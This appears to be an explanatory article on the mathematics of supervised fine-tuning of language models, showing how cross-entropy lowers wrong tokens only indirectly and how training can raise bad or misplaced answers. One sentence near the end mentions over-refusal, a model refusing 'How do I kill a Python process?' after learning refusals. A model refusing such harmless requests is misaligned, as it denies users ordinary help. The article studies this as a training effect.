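# Why supervised fine-tuning of language models does not learn from wrong answers

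## How supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer takes a model that can already predict text and trains it further on prompts paired with example answers, so that it learns to give similar answers. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, describes SFT as the most common first step after a model's initial training. Developers use it to teach a model to follow a dialogue format, perform specialised tasks and refuse harmful requests.

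SFT trains a model to imitate the answers in a dataset. Developers also have many answers that a model should not imitate, such as failed calculations, invented facts and working instructions for a crime. Standard SFT does not use these answers because of the formula that training minimises.

### From predicting text to answering

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To write text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The text the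 user supplies at the start is the prompt, and the tokens the model adds are its answer.

The probabilities come from pretraining. The model works through an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters at each position to make the token that actually follows more probable. Nobody has to label this text, because the next word serves as the correct answer. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much a model can learn this way. Predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" requires a little arithmetic, and predicting who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature.

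A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text, and the continuation is often not an answer. *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two examples from early work with GPT. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, this time to explain the theory of gravity. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of a document, but they don't help the person asking.

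Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on a list of pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ that the model should learn to reproduce. People write some of the target answers. For Aya, a multilingual collection, about 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 prompts and answers. Other target answers come from older datasets that developers recast as questions and answers, or from other language models. Even to prevent a behaviour, developers give the model an answer to imitate. Jurafsky and Martin describe how Bianchi and colleagues built safety examples in 2024 by pairing harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money, with refusals. The model trained on the refusals, without any embezzlement guide marked as an answer to avoid.

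### The loss on a target answer

A model produces an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before it. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, call this product the generative likelihood of the answer.

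Each factor begins as a raw score. At every position the network computes one number, a logit, for each token $w$ in the vocabulary $V$. The softmax function then turns the logits $u_w$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{u_v}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". Softmax turns the logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Softmax outputs always sum to one and depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all four logits would not change the probabilities.

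The cross-entropy loss compares such a distribution with the correct one. In its general form it sums over the whole vocabulary, multiplying the logarithm of each token's predicted probability by that token's correct probability and reversing the sign. In language modelling the correct distribution puts 1 on the token that actually follows and 0 on everything else, so every term but one drops out. For a target answer, what remains is

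$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

In this example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the target answer is "It is Canberra". Each word counts as one token, and the example omits the marker that would normally end the answer. The loss is calculated below with invented but plausible probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Target token | Probability given the tokens before it | Loss (negative logarithm) |
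|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Canberra | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| Whole answer | 0.12 (product) | 2.120 (sum) |

Training software usually divides the total by the number of tokens, which gives about 0.71 here, and averages over many examples. It then computes how the loss changes with each parameter and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If training raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.9, the total for this answer would fall from 2.12 to 1.02.

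Suppose that at the third position the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.6. The answer "It is Sydney" would then have a probability of 0.24, twice that of the correct answer. The loss would still be 2.12, just as it would if "Sydney" had a probability of 0.01 and thousands of irrelevant tokens shared the rest. The formula includes the probability of "Canberra" but has no separate term for any other token at that position, so a likely and damaging mistake raises the loss no more than an absurd one that users would almost never see.

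Guo and colleagues write that SFT has "only one-sided optimization power". This is a fair description of the formula, but training still affects the probabilities of wrong answers. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability "Canberra" gains at that position must come from other tokens. If "Canberra" has probability 0.9, "Sydney" can have at most 0.1. The loss does not specify how the reduction is divided among the other tokens. That depends on the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters.

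To compute the third term in the worked example, the software feeds the model the prompt and the words "It is", even if the model would have chosen different words. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice by its usual name, teacher forcing. At every position, the model receives the correct preceding tokens, and the software ignores what the model predicted for them. Since the whole target answer is available in advance, a standard model can process all its positions in a single pass, which makes the method efficient. By default, the software computes the loss only on the answer. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source training tool, the prompt tokens serve as context but add no terms to the loss.

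When the model is in use, it has no target answer to follow, and each new token depends on the tokens it has already produced, including any mistakes. During SFT, the model writes no answers of its own, so the wrong answers it would have written never come up, and nothing marks them as wrong.

### Where SFT stands among the stages of training

The usual sequence has four stages:

1. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of general text.
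2. SFT continues with the same loss on prompts and target answers.
3. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to one prompt, one of them marked better, so that the better answer gains probability relative to the other.
4. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more probable.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for a family of models whose data and code are public. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with two shorter runs on selected text and long documents, and then applied SFT, followed by preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, everything before SFT took about 47 days, while SFT and the later stages took about nine. The datasets for these later stages are also much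 smaller. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe as far as preference optimisation, using 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 pairs of answers.

Developers don't always follow this conventional order. Ettinger and colleagues also released a variant, RL-Zero, that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and then merged their abilities into one model. During the merger, the final model wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. Answers sampled from the model being trained, like these, are called on-policy data.

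### Where negative answers come from

A negative answer responds to the same prompt as the target answer, but someone knows or presumes it to be wrong, harmful or worse than the target. Developers have a steady supply of negative answers, many of which are by-products of the later stages.

Preference data are the most obvious source of negative answers, since every pair has a rejected member. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public collection, the prompt is a question about what malaria is. The preferred answer is a definition quoted from a health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." Like many negative answers, the rejected one is only worse than the alternative, not false or harmful. An annotator who ranks four answers produces six pairs, each with a rejected answer.

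Developers also create such pairs without asking anyone to judge the individual answers. In one method, delta learning, they take the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, assuming that the stronger model usually does better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference data for Olmo 3 includes 125,000 such pairs, with Qwen3-32B as the strong model and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one.

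Problems with checkable solutions give more reliable negative answers, because a program can compare the result of a calculation with the known result or run code against tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a training recipe in which a fixed set of rules, rather than a learned model of human preferences, checks answers to school and competition mathematics problems and to instructions with verifiable constraints. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and rates each by its reward relative to the others in the group. Whenever some attempts succeed and others fail, the group contains negative answers that the model itself has just written.

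Guo and colleagues skip the checking. They sample answers from the model as it was before fine-tuning, adding instructions to the prompt that encourage bad output, and treat these answers as potentially negative. This takes little effort and works for any prompt, but some of the answers may be good, and the method has no judge to identify them.

An SFT dataset has no field for any of this material. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* lists the fields that each kind of training requires, and the main types compare as follows.

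| Type of dataset | Fields | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and completion | prompt, completion | SFT |
| Preference | prompt, chosen, rejected | Preference optimisation on pairs |
| Unpaired preference | prompt, completion, label (true or false) | Preference optimisation without pairs |
| Prompt only | prompt | Reinforcement learning, where the model writes the answers |

The documentation's example of the preference type has the prompt "The sky is", the chosen completion "blue" and the rejected completion "green". To convert such a dataset for SFT, the documentation says to delete the rejected column and rename the chosen one. Moving "green" into the completion field would be worse than deleting it, because "green" would then be a target and training would make it more probable. A developer can include a mistake in an example and label it as a mistake, but training will still make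 the model more likely to reproduce whatever text is in the target answer.

The model can still give the deleted answers. All of its probabilities depend on the same parameters, so a training step that makes "blue" more probable after one prompt also changes the probabilities of countless answers that no dataset contains, both to that prompt and to others. What does the model learn about answers that never appear in its training?

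## What one training step does to answers outside the data

SFT lowers the score of every token that is not the target, including tokens that appear nowhere in the data. Descriptions of the method often contradict this. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, write that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer tokens". They reason that only the target's term survives in the loss. This is true, but that term still contains the other tokens' logits, because softmax divides by a total over the whole vocabulary.

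### The gradient at one position

Take a single position in the target answer, with logits $u_w$, probabilities $p_w$ and target token $y$. The loss there is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -u_y + \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{u_v}$$

The first part contains only the target's logit. The second contains every logit in the vocabulary, and its derivative with respect to any one of them is that token's probability. Together they give

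$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_w} = \begin{cases} p_w - 1 & \text{if } w = y \\ p_w & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so if the logits could move freely, a step of size $\eta$ would raise the target's logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and lower the logit of every other token $w$ by $\eta p_w$. The rise equals the sum of the falls. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a flow from each other token to the target, equal to that token's probability. In its example, four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the target. With $\eta = 1$, their logits change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1.

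The cross-entropy gradient penalises each token outside the data in proportion to its probability, whether or not the token is wrong.

A token's probability can rise even when its logit falls. Every such step lowers the combined probability of the non-target tokens, but a rare one can gain while a dominant one loses. Suppose the target has probability 0.05, one wrong token has 0.90 and another has 0.05. After one step of size 1, their probabilities are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The rare wrong token's probability nearly doubles because the dominant token loses so much that the other tokens' shares grow.

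Training updates the network's shared parameters, not the logits themselves, so the derivation gives only the direct effect on the logits at one position. Hong and colleagues saw rejected answers also gain probability while a model trained only on the preferred ones. That result concerns whole answers under shared parameters, so the gradient at a single position does not determine it.

### A worked step: 9.11 or 9.9?

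Language models have been known to answer the question "Which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9?" incorrectly, and Guo and colleagues use it to motivate a different training objective. Suppose the target answer is "The bigger number between 9.11 and 9.9 is 9.9". After the final "9.", the model assigns probability 0.30 to the correct token "9", 0.60 to the wrong token "11" and 0.10 to one other token.

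One step of size 1 changes the three logits by +0.70, −0.60 and −0.10. Multiplying each old probability by $e$ raised to the change in its logit gives 0.604, 0.329 and 0.090, and dividing these by their sum, 1.024, gives the new probabilities. Repeating the calculation gives the later rows.

| | "9" (right) | "11" (wrong) | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
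| After two steps | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| After three steps | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Training on a single target answer almost halves the probability of the wrong answer 9.11, even though no label marks it as a mistake. Guo and colleagues warn that the wrong token might still be likely after such training, and here its probability is still 0.32. The downward push on the token "11" also weakens as its probability falls. Its logit drops by 0.60 in the first step, 0.32 in the second and 0.19 in the third.

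A training step barely lowers the probability of a wrong token that is already rare. If "10" had started with a probability of 0.01 as the third token, the first step would have lowered it to about 0.0097. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove the most frequent mistakes, but not if a rare mistake does the most harm.

A training step can lower the probability of a correct answer as much as that of a wrong one. If the model gives 0.30 to "The", the first token of the target, and 0.60 to "9", the first token of the equally correct reply "9.9 is bigger", one step lowers the probability of "9" from 0.60 to 0.32, the same drop as for the error. The gradient depends on the probabilities and on which of them belongs to the target, and these are the same in both cases.

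### After the first wrong token

Teacher forcing limits where training lowers the logits of wrong tokens. A wrong answer to a training prompt matches the target up to some point and then differs. Training lowers the logit of the first wrong token, but no training position comes after that token.

A model might begin its answer with "9.11 has more digits after the point" when the target answer starts with "The". Training on the target has made "9" less likely as an opening, but it has never computed a loss on what should follow "9.11 has more digits after the point". It therefore hasn't directly made "so it is bigger" less likely there, or "but that does not make it bigger" more likely. How the model continues comes from pretraining or from the indirect effects of fine-tuning on the shared parameters.

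Li and colleagues point out that SFT corresponds to behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a learner directly copies an expert's actions. A driver who had only copied an expert in the middle of the lane would have no examples of steering back from the edge. Similarly, SFT can make a language model's first wrong step rarer without making the model better at noticing that it has taken one. Target answers that contain a mistake followed by its correction would provide examples of recovery, but they would also train the model to write the mistake.

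### Short answers and long ones

The limit that "Canberra" sets on "Sydney" at a single position has a counterpart for whole answers:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid x) \le 1 - P(\text{target} \mid x)$$

This bound meaningfully limits wrong answers when the target is one token, but barely limits them when the target is long. A target answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of $0.9^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. By most standards this model fits its data well, with a loss of only 0.105 per token, yet the bound allows wrong answers a total probability of up to 0.9999999993. Even at 0.99 per token, the target would have a probability of only 0.13. For a 200-token answer to reach 0.9, its tokens would need an average probability of about 0.9995, which would mean the model had memorised that wording.

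A model that writes good answers can still give a long target a tiny probability, because there are many good ways to write 200 tokens and most of the remaining probability may well belong to them. The loss on this one answer would be the same if that probability belonged to bad answers instead. The bound still holds at each position, but the model can diverge from the target at any of the 200 positions, and it almost always does at one of them.

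### The cost of a few bad answers

The loss does rise when a model gives probability to bad answers, since good answers must lose it. The rise is easy to calculate. Suppose a model moves a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability from good answers to bad ones and takes it evenly, so that every good answer keeps $1 - \varepsilon$ of what it had. The loss on any target answer then grows by

$$-\log(1 - \varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon$$

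For a share of 1%, the loss increases by about 0.01 nats per answer (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The 200-token answer above had a loss of 21 nats, so this is an increase of about 0.05%.

The loss rises by the same 0.01 nats when the probability of a single token falls from 0.500 to 0.495. Answering badly one time in a hundred therefore raises the loss only as much as assigning a slightly lower probability to one adjective in the answer. In a service that handles a million requests a day, that rate produces 10,000 bad answers. The increase in loss is the same whether the bad answers are clumsy sentences or invented drug doses.

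So a model can reach a very low loss and still fail often enough for users to notice. If training stops when the loss has nearly levelled off, that last 1% may remain.

### With unlimited data

None of this makes cross-entropy the wrong formula in principle. Let $P^*$ be the distribution from which the target answers come. The average loss over endless fresh answers to a prompt then splits into two parts:

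$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P^*}\left[-\log P(y \mid x)\right] = H(P^*) + \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)$$

The entropy $H(P^*)$ measures how much the target answers themselves vary, and no model can remove it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the excess that comes from the difference between the model and the target distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the data are clean, $P^*$ gives no probability to bad answers, and at the minimum neither does the model. With unlimited clean data for every prompt, a flexible enough network and training that reaches the minimum, SFT would eliminate bad answers without seeing a single one. (A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so strictly it would approach this state.)

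Reversing the calculation for the 1% share gives a better bound than the one above. If $P^*$ contains no bad answers, their total probability under the model is at most $1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the excess loss per answer. An excess of 0.01 nats per answer therefore limits bad answers to 1%. But an excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 200-token answer, which allows up to 86% bad answers. A developer cannot easily check which case applies, because the measured loss also includes an unknown amount due to the variety of good answers.

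An SFT dataset often has one target answer for each of its prompts and none for nearly all the prompts that users will send. The loss on a training prompt is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the one recorded answer, which leaves none for any other answer, good or bad. The training loss does not determine how the model answers new prompts, so two models with identical losses could differ in how often they answer them badly. The limit on what SFT learns about wrong answers therefore comes from finite data and from how the model generalises. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish pretraining, where data are abundant enough for cross-entropy to approximate the underlying distribution, from SFT, where they are not.

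There is some direct evidence that more target data brings a model towards the target distribution. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, or how similar they are on average. The ratio of the model's figure to the target population's is 1 when the model is as varied as the population, and 2 when it has half as many effective choices. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were too repetitive, and with enough survey data all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both directions.

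They also prove that the gap between the model's figure and the target's cannot exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the variety of the model's answers must approach the target's as the excess loss goes to zero. For long answers, the theorem has the same weakness as the simpler bounds. An excess of 2 nats permits a gap of 1.41, but both figures lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1. The experiments measured variety, not correctness, and a model could repeat itself at the human rate yet be wrong more often than humans. The results do support the claims that standard SFT has no built-in tendency to move the model away from its target distribution, and that a good part of the mismatch shrinks as data grow.

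### Good alternatives lose probability too

With finite data, the push that lowers "11" also lowers acceptable answers that are missing from the dataset. In an example from Li and colleagues, training on "I like coffee" lowers the probability of "tea" as the last word, though it would have been just as reasonable. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports many positions where a model divides its probability almost evenly among a few tokens. In one solution to an equation, the word after "Now," could be "divide", "let" or "we", each with a probability of one third. With "divide" as the target, one step of size 1 would lower "let" and "we" to 0.21 each, though a correct solution could continue with either.

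The push also has no natural stopping point, because the loss can fall further as long as any other token has some probability. Li and colleagues list this as one of two limitations of cross-entropy. The other is that the loss lowers all alternatives regardless of their meaning.

How much variety a model loses in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, for three passes over UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 prompts with answers written by other language models. They then sampled 32 answers to each of 100 questions and scored their diversity from 0 to 100. After SFT, a score based on overlapping word sequences fell from 73.6 to 71.1, and a score based on meaning fell from 14.2 to 13.9. They call the reduction significant, but both drops are small. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because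 the untuned model needed five worked examples in its prompt to answer at all, and these narrow its output.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write that researchers often mention the loss of variety but have seldom tested it formally. They tested nine models, several of them only pretrained, and conclude that SFT does narrow what a model generates. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining.

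I think this result is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding by Skobelev and colleagues that SFT made most of their models more varied on the surveys. The starting models differed, and the difference in data probably matters as much. The survey experiments began with instruction-tuned models that were already too repetitive, and trained them on many different people's answers to the same questions. An ordinary instruction dataset has far fewer answers per prompt, and a model fresh from pretraining has more variety to lose. SFT moves a model towards its data, so whether its answers become more or less varied depends on both the data and the starting model.

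Wang and colleagues measured the loss of alternatives most directly. They compared three models fine-tuned on UltraFeedback with the base models they came from. Each base model wrote solutions to 300 competition mathematics problems, and then both it and its fine-tuned version computed next-token probabilities at every position in those solutions. Each base model gave a probability of at least 5% to roughly 39,000 to 54,000 alternative tokens. Standard SFT pushed between 3.7% and 13.3% of these below a probability of 0.1%. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a variant that weights each target token by the probability the model already gives it, pushed about 70% below that level. Some of the tokens above the 5% threshold are errors, so the count mixes good alternatives with bad ones.

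Repeated sampling gives a better idea of whether the lost answers include useful ones. If a developer draws many attempts and keeps one that passes a test, a model with more varied answers has more chances to succeed. Li and colleagues compared standard SFT with their own method, GEM, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests. With one attempt per problem, standard SFT solved 32.7% and GEM 32.6%; with 100 attempts, standard SFT solved 75.5% and GEM 82.5%. After fine-tuning, average scores on six general benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with standard SFT and 0.3 with GEM.

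Standard SFT lowers each logit by the token's probability. GEM changes these weights in the gradient by sharpening the probabilities first, so the logits of likely alternatives fall more and those of rare ones fall less. In the 9.11 example, with the setting Li and colleagues used, the logit of "11" would fall by 0.69 instead of 0.60, and that of the third token by 0.05 instead of 0.10. Simply adding a reward for variety to the loss raised the probability of nonsense tokens, and an answer about Atlantis contained stray fragments of other languages and code.

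LP-SFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains on the target token as standard SFT does, but adds a term that keeps the base model's ten most likely tokens, excluding the target, in their original proportions to one another. This cut the share of lost alternatives to between 0.8% and 1.8%. After training on UltraFeedback with LP-SFT, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 87.6% of mathematics problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 81.0% after standard SFT and 89.4% for the base model. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, standard SFT remained better at mathematics.

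Variety also matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers that the model produces. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) add a term that pulls the target's probability towards one half, but only at positions where the model's top few tokens leave room for alternatives. They trained two models on 20,000 examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, their method scored slightly below standard SFT on eight mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards, it averaged 57.2 against standard SFT's 56.0 on a Qwen model, and 37.7 against 35.7 on a Llama model. These gains are modest, and on the Llama model the method did no better than standard SFT at some settings of how many positions the term covered. GEM finished below standard SFT on both models.

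All these methods use the model's own probabilities to decide which alternatives to protect, so they can protect its mistakes too. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the general approach as replacing the target's probability of 1 with a distribution that leaves some probability for the alternatives. Suppose that distribution gave 0.8 to "9" and divided the other 0.2 among the alternatives in proportion to the model's current probabilities. The wrong token "11" would receive 0.17, and training would hold it near that level. LP-SFT would let the probability of "11" fall as the target's rises, but would keep it six times that of the third token. To lower the probability of "11" and spare "9.9 is bigger", training needs information about which of them is wrong.

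## Why bad answers can become more likely when only good ones are trained

Training on a good answer can raise the probability of a bad one, even though each step lowers the logits of the wrong tokens at the positions it covers. The simplest cause is shared wording. The target answer "It is Canberra" and the wrong answer "It is Sydney" begin with the same two words, so training on the first also makes the opening of the second more likely. Suppose a few training steps change the probabilities like this:

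| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "is" | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "Sydney" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Whole answer "It is Canberra" | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Whole answer "It is Sydney" | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The answer "It is Sydney" becomes more likely even though the probability of "Sydney" at the third position falls by a third, because the model now starts with "It is" more often. The probability of the correct answer rises far more. The wrong answer was twice as likely as the correct one before training, but is less likely than the correct one afterwards.

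Training on one answer can also change the probability of answers that share no words with it, because the model computes all their probabilities with the same parameters. An update that makes a polite, complete reply to one question more likely tends to make such replies more likely in general, including wrong ones.

### The pilot experiment with OPT-350M

In an early demonstration, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference pairs. They never trained the model on the rejected answers, but they recorded the log-probabilities of those answers for each batch. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers rose together, and the rejected answers were sometimes more likely than the chosen ones.

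They attribute the rise in the rejected answers' probability to the lack of a penalty for those answers in cross-entropy. That could explain why nothing stopped the rise, but not what caused it. They also say that the loss guides the model towards the intended domain, which here is dialogue. This comes closer to a cause, because the rejected answers are dialogue too, so training on the good answers could make the rejected ones more likely as well.

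The two answers in a pair are often very similar. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to get the smell of cigarettes out of a room. The chosen answer asks the user what happened, and the rejected one offers more help if the user describes the situation. Neither explains how to remove the smell. Training a model to write the chosen answer should make the rejected one more likely too, and it would be odd to call that a failure.

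The pilot used one model with 350 million parameters, and the result appears only as a pair of curves. The pilot also had no control text, such as sentences from an unrelated source, so it cannot distinguish learning to write bad answers from learning to write dialogue.

### How one update reaches another answer

For a small training step, the effect on another answer has a simple form. Let $u$ be the answer that the model trains on, $o$ any other answer, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\eta$ the step size. Then

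$$\Delta \log P(o) \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log P(o) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(u)$$

Each gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises that answer's probability fastest. Training on $u$ makes $o$ more likely if the two directions overlap and less likely if they oppose each other.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared a product of this kind with the change from a real training step, and the two matched almost perfectly. They checked this for preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, but the approximation does not depend on the loss. They warn against using single-step effects to explain a whole training run, because the gradients change as the model changes.

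Ren and Sutherland split the effect into three factors. For a single token, with $x_u$ as the text before the trained token $y_u$ and $x_o$ as any other text, the changes in the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens after $x_o$ are

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

- $G$ is the gap between the model's probabilities after $x_u$ and the target, which puts 1 on $y_u$ and 0 on every other token. It is the same gradient on the logits as before.
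- $K$ is the product of the logits' gradients in the two contexts, a matrix known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. It determines how far an update made for $x_u$ also moves the logits after $x_o$.
- $A$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, weighted by probability, so that the probabilities still sum to one.

For example, the earlier training step on whether 9.11 or 9.9 is the bigger number changed the logits of "9", "11" and the third token by +0.70, −0.60 and −0.10. If the question is instead which software release is newer, 9.11 or 9.9, the correct token is "11", because version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. Suppose the model starts with the same three probabilities on this question, and $K$ carries over half of each logit change.

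| | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "11" (right for versions) | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| "9" (wrong for versions) | +0.35 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Other token | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One training step on a correct answer has made the wrong answer to a similar question almost as likely as the right one. The two questions look nearly identical, and $K$ depends on how similarly the network processes the two contexts, not on whether an answer is correct.

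For whole answers, the same calculation adds up the influence of every token in the trained answer on each token of the observed answer. Each token's context includes the answer so far, so the similarity depends on the wording of both answers as well as on the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the calculation by applying the decomposition only to the first token. Such refusals are a natural example of this effect, since a model that learns to refuse "How do I kill my neighbour?" may also become more likely to refuse "How do I kill a Python process?"

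### What happens to other answers during SFT

Ren and Sutherland tested this account on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on small Qwen1.5 models. They trained the models for several passes on the preferred answers to 5,000 prompts from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of those prompts. The main trends were the same in all five models they compared.

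| Answer measured | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Target answer | Rises throughout |
| Rejected answer to the same prompt | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rewordings of the target | Rise slightly, then fall |
| Preferred answer to a prompt from the test set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls, usually sooner |
| Target answer to another training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly than the target |
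| The target's words in random order | Falls throughout |

The probability of the rejected answer rose at first, as in the pilot experiment, but so did the probability of a random English sentence unrelated to the prompt. The early rise is therefore weak evidence that the model was learning anything specific to bad answers. The probability of shuffled words fell from the start, so the model was not giving more probability to every sequence in the test.

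A more specific check compared training on the preferred answers with training on the rejected ones. When the model trained on the preferred answers, the probability of their rewordings fell more slowly than that of the answers the model had written before fine-tuning, but the probability of reworded rejected answers did not. When it trained on the rejected answers, the pattern reversed. Training on an answer therefore does raise the probability of similar answers relative to the model's earlier ones.

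These neighbours can be similar in style but very different in meaning. Training on ChatGPT's rewording of an answer raised the probability of other ChatGPT text more than that of the original answer, even though some of that text reworded the other answer in the pair. Ren and Sutherland also found that rewordings that kept the format and changed the meaning were usually more probable than those that kept the meaning and changed the format. They take this as a sign that SFT may be more sensitive to format. This is weaker evidence than the effect of ChatGPT's style, because a sentence can be more probable without having gained more probability from training.

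They explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Similarity to the target makes an answer more likely, while the target's growing share of the probability makes all other answers less likely. As the model fits the target better, $G$ shrinks, and the first effect weakens until the second outweighs it.

The decomposition does not fully explain this timing, because the push also comes from $G$ and should shrink with it. The content of the updates may matter more than their size. Early updates can teach the model what all the target answers have in common, which also makes the rejected answers more likely. Once the model has learned this, the remaining loss comes from the details of particular answers, and learning those details takes probability away from every alternative.

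Zhang and Wu (2024) report in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* that models learn factual knowledge "stably but slowly" during fine-tuning and need considerable capacity to do so, which fits this explanation. If models learn the format before the facts, right and wrong answers in the same format should both become more likely early in fine-tuning.

### Answers that belong to other prompts

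Unlike the other alternatives, the target answer to a different training prompt kept becoming more likely throughout training, even after a prompt it did not answer. Training directly raised the answer's probability after its own prompt, and part of that increase carried over to the other prompt.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts that belong to question B. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the explanation hypothetical and illustrates it with a model that imports a function called "fscore" from a Python library that has no such function. The name might come from online discussions of the F1 score, where it would be harmless shorthand. Because the borrowed text in this example comes from pretraining, the example illustrates the error but doesn't show that SFT causes it.

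The measurements also don't show that the rise in probability is enough to cause hallucinations. A misplaced answer can become many times more likely and still be too rare to observe. Part of the rise may also be unrelated to the prompt, if the model has become more likely to write that text anywhere. To test the hypothesis, a researcher could check whether fine-tuned models write phrases from other training answers, and whether they do so more often when the two prompts are similar.

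### Whether the gap between good and bad answers widens

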